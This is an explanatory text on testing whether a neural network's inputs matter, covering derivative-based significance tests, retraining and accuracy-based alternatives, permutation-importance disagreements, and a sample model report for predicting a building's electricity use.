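*Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) develops a formal test based on derivatives. Suppose the outcome is f₀(x) plus noise, where f₀ is the unknown true regression function. The null hypothesis for an input is that the mean squared derivative of f₀ with respect to that input is zero, which means the expected outcome never changes with the input while the others stay fixed. The test statistic is the mean squared derivative of the fitted network.

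The test assumes independent data points, a smooth true function and inputs that can take any combination of values within a box-shaped region. The network must have a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, with more units as the data grow, and training must come close to the best possible fit. The proof requires a single hidden layer because deeper networks would exceed its limit on network complexity. The result holds only for large samples.

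Since the statistic is positive even for an irrelevant input, the test requires the distribution of values that arise by chance. Horel and Giesecke prove that, after rescaling, the network's error behaves like a random function in large samples. The rescaled statistic for an irrelevant input behaves like the mean squared derivative of that random function. They approximate its distribution in two ways:

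- The series method writes the random function as a sum of sine and cosine waves and keeps a limited number of them. It needs an unknown scale factor, which they estimate by adding noise inputs to the network.
- The discretisation method generates 500 networks with random weights and draws a random number for each, with a wider spread for networks with larger outputs. It picks the network with the largest number and records its mean squared derivative. Repeating the draw 10,000 times gives the distribution.

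The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the rescaled statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution.

The theory also implies that the slopes a model fits to irrelevant inputs by chance shrink slowly as the data grows. With eight inputs, halving the typical slope of an irrelevant input takes about 14 times as much data, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

In their simulation, eight inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome is

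8 + x1² + x2 × x3 + cos(x4) + exp(x5 × x6) + 0.1 × x7 + noise.

The input x8 is irrelevant. They trained a network with 25 hidden units on 100,000 points. For comparison, they also recorded how much the error rose when they left out each input and refitted the network:

| Input | Mean squared derivative | Rise in error without the input |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.31 | 0.089 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.33 | 0.112 |
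| x4 | 0.27 | 0.021 |
| x5 and x6 | 0.48 | 0.130 |
| x7 | 0.010 | 0.0035 |
| x8 | 0.0000042 | 0.0000035 |

The statistic for x7 correctly equals the square of its coefficient, 0.1. The input x1 has by far the largest statistic, but leaving it out reduces accuracy less than leaving out x2, x3, x5 or x6. The test statistic therefore doesn't rank inputs by how much accuracy depends on them.

Over 250 simulated data sets, both methods detected all seven relevant inputs every time. At the 5% level, the test should wrongly reject the null hypothesis for x8 in 5% of data sets. It did so in 35% with the series method and in none with the discretisation method, a result Horel and Giesecke call perfect. But an exact 5% test would produce about 12 false rejections in 250 data sets, so the discretisation version rejects too rarely. It still found every relevant input because even the weakest had a statistic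 2,400 times that of x8. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well the test detects weak effects. When Horel and Giesecke repeated the simulation with moderately correlated inputs, the discretisation method again found every relevant input and wrongly rejected once.

They also applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 standardised inputs and the logarithm of the price as the outcome. Of the 68 inputs, 64 were significant. The last sale price had the largest statistic, 1.64, followed by land area at 1.62 and the month of sale at 1.34. House size came tenth, at 0.057, possibly because the tax valuations among the inputs already reflect it. These data also don't meet the test's assumptions, because the month of sale isn't continuous and several of the tax figures are closely related.

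If the assumptions hold, a rejection is evidence that the expected outcome changes with the input somewhere in the data when the other inputs are held fixed. The effect may still be small, since almost any effect becomes significant with enough data. A rejection also doesn't show that one input matters more than another, because the test compares each input's effect with zero, not with the effects of other inputs. An input with no significant result may still have an effect too weak to detect.

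Mandel and Barnett use the same statistic but replace the large-sample theory with retraining. They shuffle the input being tested, train a new network and compute its mean squared derivative for that input, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these values that exceed the original one. The test works with 500 data points and with two hidden layers, but testing ten inputs would take about 5,000 training runs. It also needs nearly independent inputs. In their simulations, the false rejection rate was 5% with independent inputs, 9% when the average absolute correlation was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60. Shuffling an input removes its correlation with the others, so its slope probably varies less in the retrained networks than in the original one.

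In later work, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (*AICO*, 2025) test the model's accuracy instead of its slopes. They replace an input with a fixed value, such as its mean in the training data, and record how the error changes for each held-out case. The input is significant if the error rises in clearly more than half of the cases. The test requires no retraining and works for any type of model. In ten trials, each with 19 inputs and 500,000 test cases, it found all 12 relevant inputs every time and never selected an irrelevant one. Because the test depends on the median case, it can miss an input that matters only to a minority, such as input C in the α-curve example.

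### Permutation importance and disagreements

The last check compares the scores with permutation importance on held-out data. Halving the permutation importance under squared error and taking the square root puts it on the same scale as the spread-scaled score. Recording the mean squared change in the predictions for each shuffle also helps identify the cause of a disagreement.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
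|---|---|---|
| High derivative, low permutation importance, and shuffling barely changes the predictions | Ripples or a small steep region | Compare with larger steps and plot the α-curve |
| High derivative, low permutation importance, but shuffling changes the predictions a lot | The model has fitted noise | Compare with the noise floor |
| Low derivative, high permutation importance | Saturation, jumps or a steep region that the data points missed | Take larger steps, or predict at each level of a binary input |
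| Half the permutation importance exceeds the variance of the predictions | Shuffling creates impossible combinations of correlated inputs | Shuffle only among similar cases |
| Scores vary between random seeds, accuracy does not | The data don't determine the separate slopes | Move the correlated inputs together |
| Scores vary only between resamples | Too few data | Collect more data, or report the inputs as tied |
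| Preprocessing changes the ranking but not the predictions | A nonlinear transformation changes the weight of each data point | Convert to one scale, or use prediction reliance |
| Preprocessing changes both | Scaling or lost information led to a different fitted model | Compare the models' predictions and held-out accuracy |

Pizarroso and colleagues report a disagreement of this kind for a network with five hidden units, trained on the California housing data. Longitude and latitude have the largest derivatives, but permutation importance ranks the average numbers of rooms and occupants first. It gives both location inputs negative scores, meaning that shuffling either one improves the network's predictions. Pizarroso and colleagues favour the derivative ranking because a map of house prices shows large differences between places. The map shows that location carries information about prices,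 but not that this network uses it well. Shuffling can create impossible locations, but these are unlikely to explain the negative scores because they would normally increase the error. A pipeline mistake could explain them, such as giving the network raw inputs during permutation when it expected standardised ones. The first check is whether both calculations start from the same predictions. If they do, comparing the change in the predictions with the change in the error would show whether the network has learned a misleading effect of location.

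### A model report

Suppose a neural network predicts how much electricity an office building uses in a day from the number of people inside, the outdoor temperature and the wind speed. The scores, in kWh except where noted, are:

| | People | Temperature | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | 2.0 per person | 10.2 per °C | 1.2 per m/s |
| Standard deviation of the input | 50 people | 8 °C | 2.5 m/s |
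| Spread-scaled score | 100 | 82 | 3 |
| Range over 40 refits | 94 to 107 | 74 to 90 | 1 to 6 |
| Average change for a step of one standard deviation | 100 | 92 | 3 |
| Square root of half the permutation importance | 100 | 72 | close to 0 |

A short report to go with these scores could read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Output | Predicted electricity use of one building, in kWh per day |
| Points | 365 held-out days, following three years of training data |
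| Units | Slopes per person, per °C and per m/s, multiplied by each input's standard deviation over the same 365 days |
| Pipeline stage | Raw inputs, before standardisation; output converted back to kWh |
| Shape | The slope in temperature is negative on cold days and positive on hot days, so its signed mean is close to 0 |
| Uncertainty | 20 refits with new seeds and 20 on resampled weeks; the number of people scored higher than temperature in all 40 |
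| Noise floor | The highest of 19 noise columns scored 5, so wind speed is indistinguishable from noise |
| Correlation | No two inputs have a correlation above 0.2, and no input is predictable from the other two |
| Claim | Relative to their usual variation, small changes in the number of people shift this network's predictions more than small changes in temperature do. The ranking doesn't show how much electricity the building would save if fewer people came in. |
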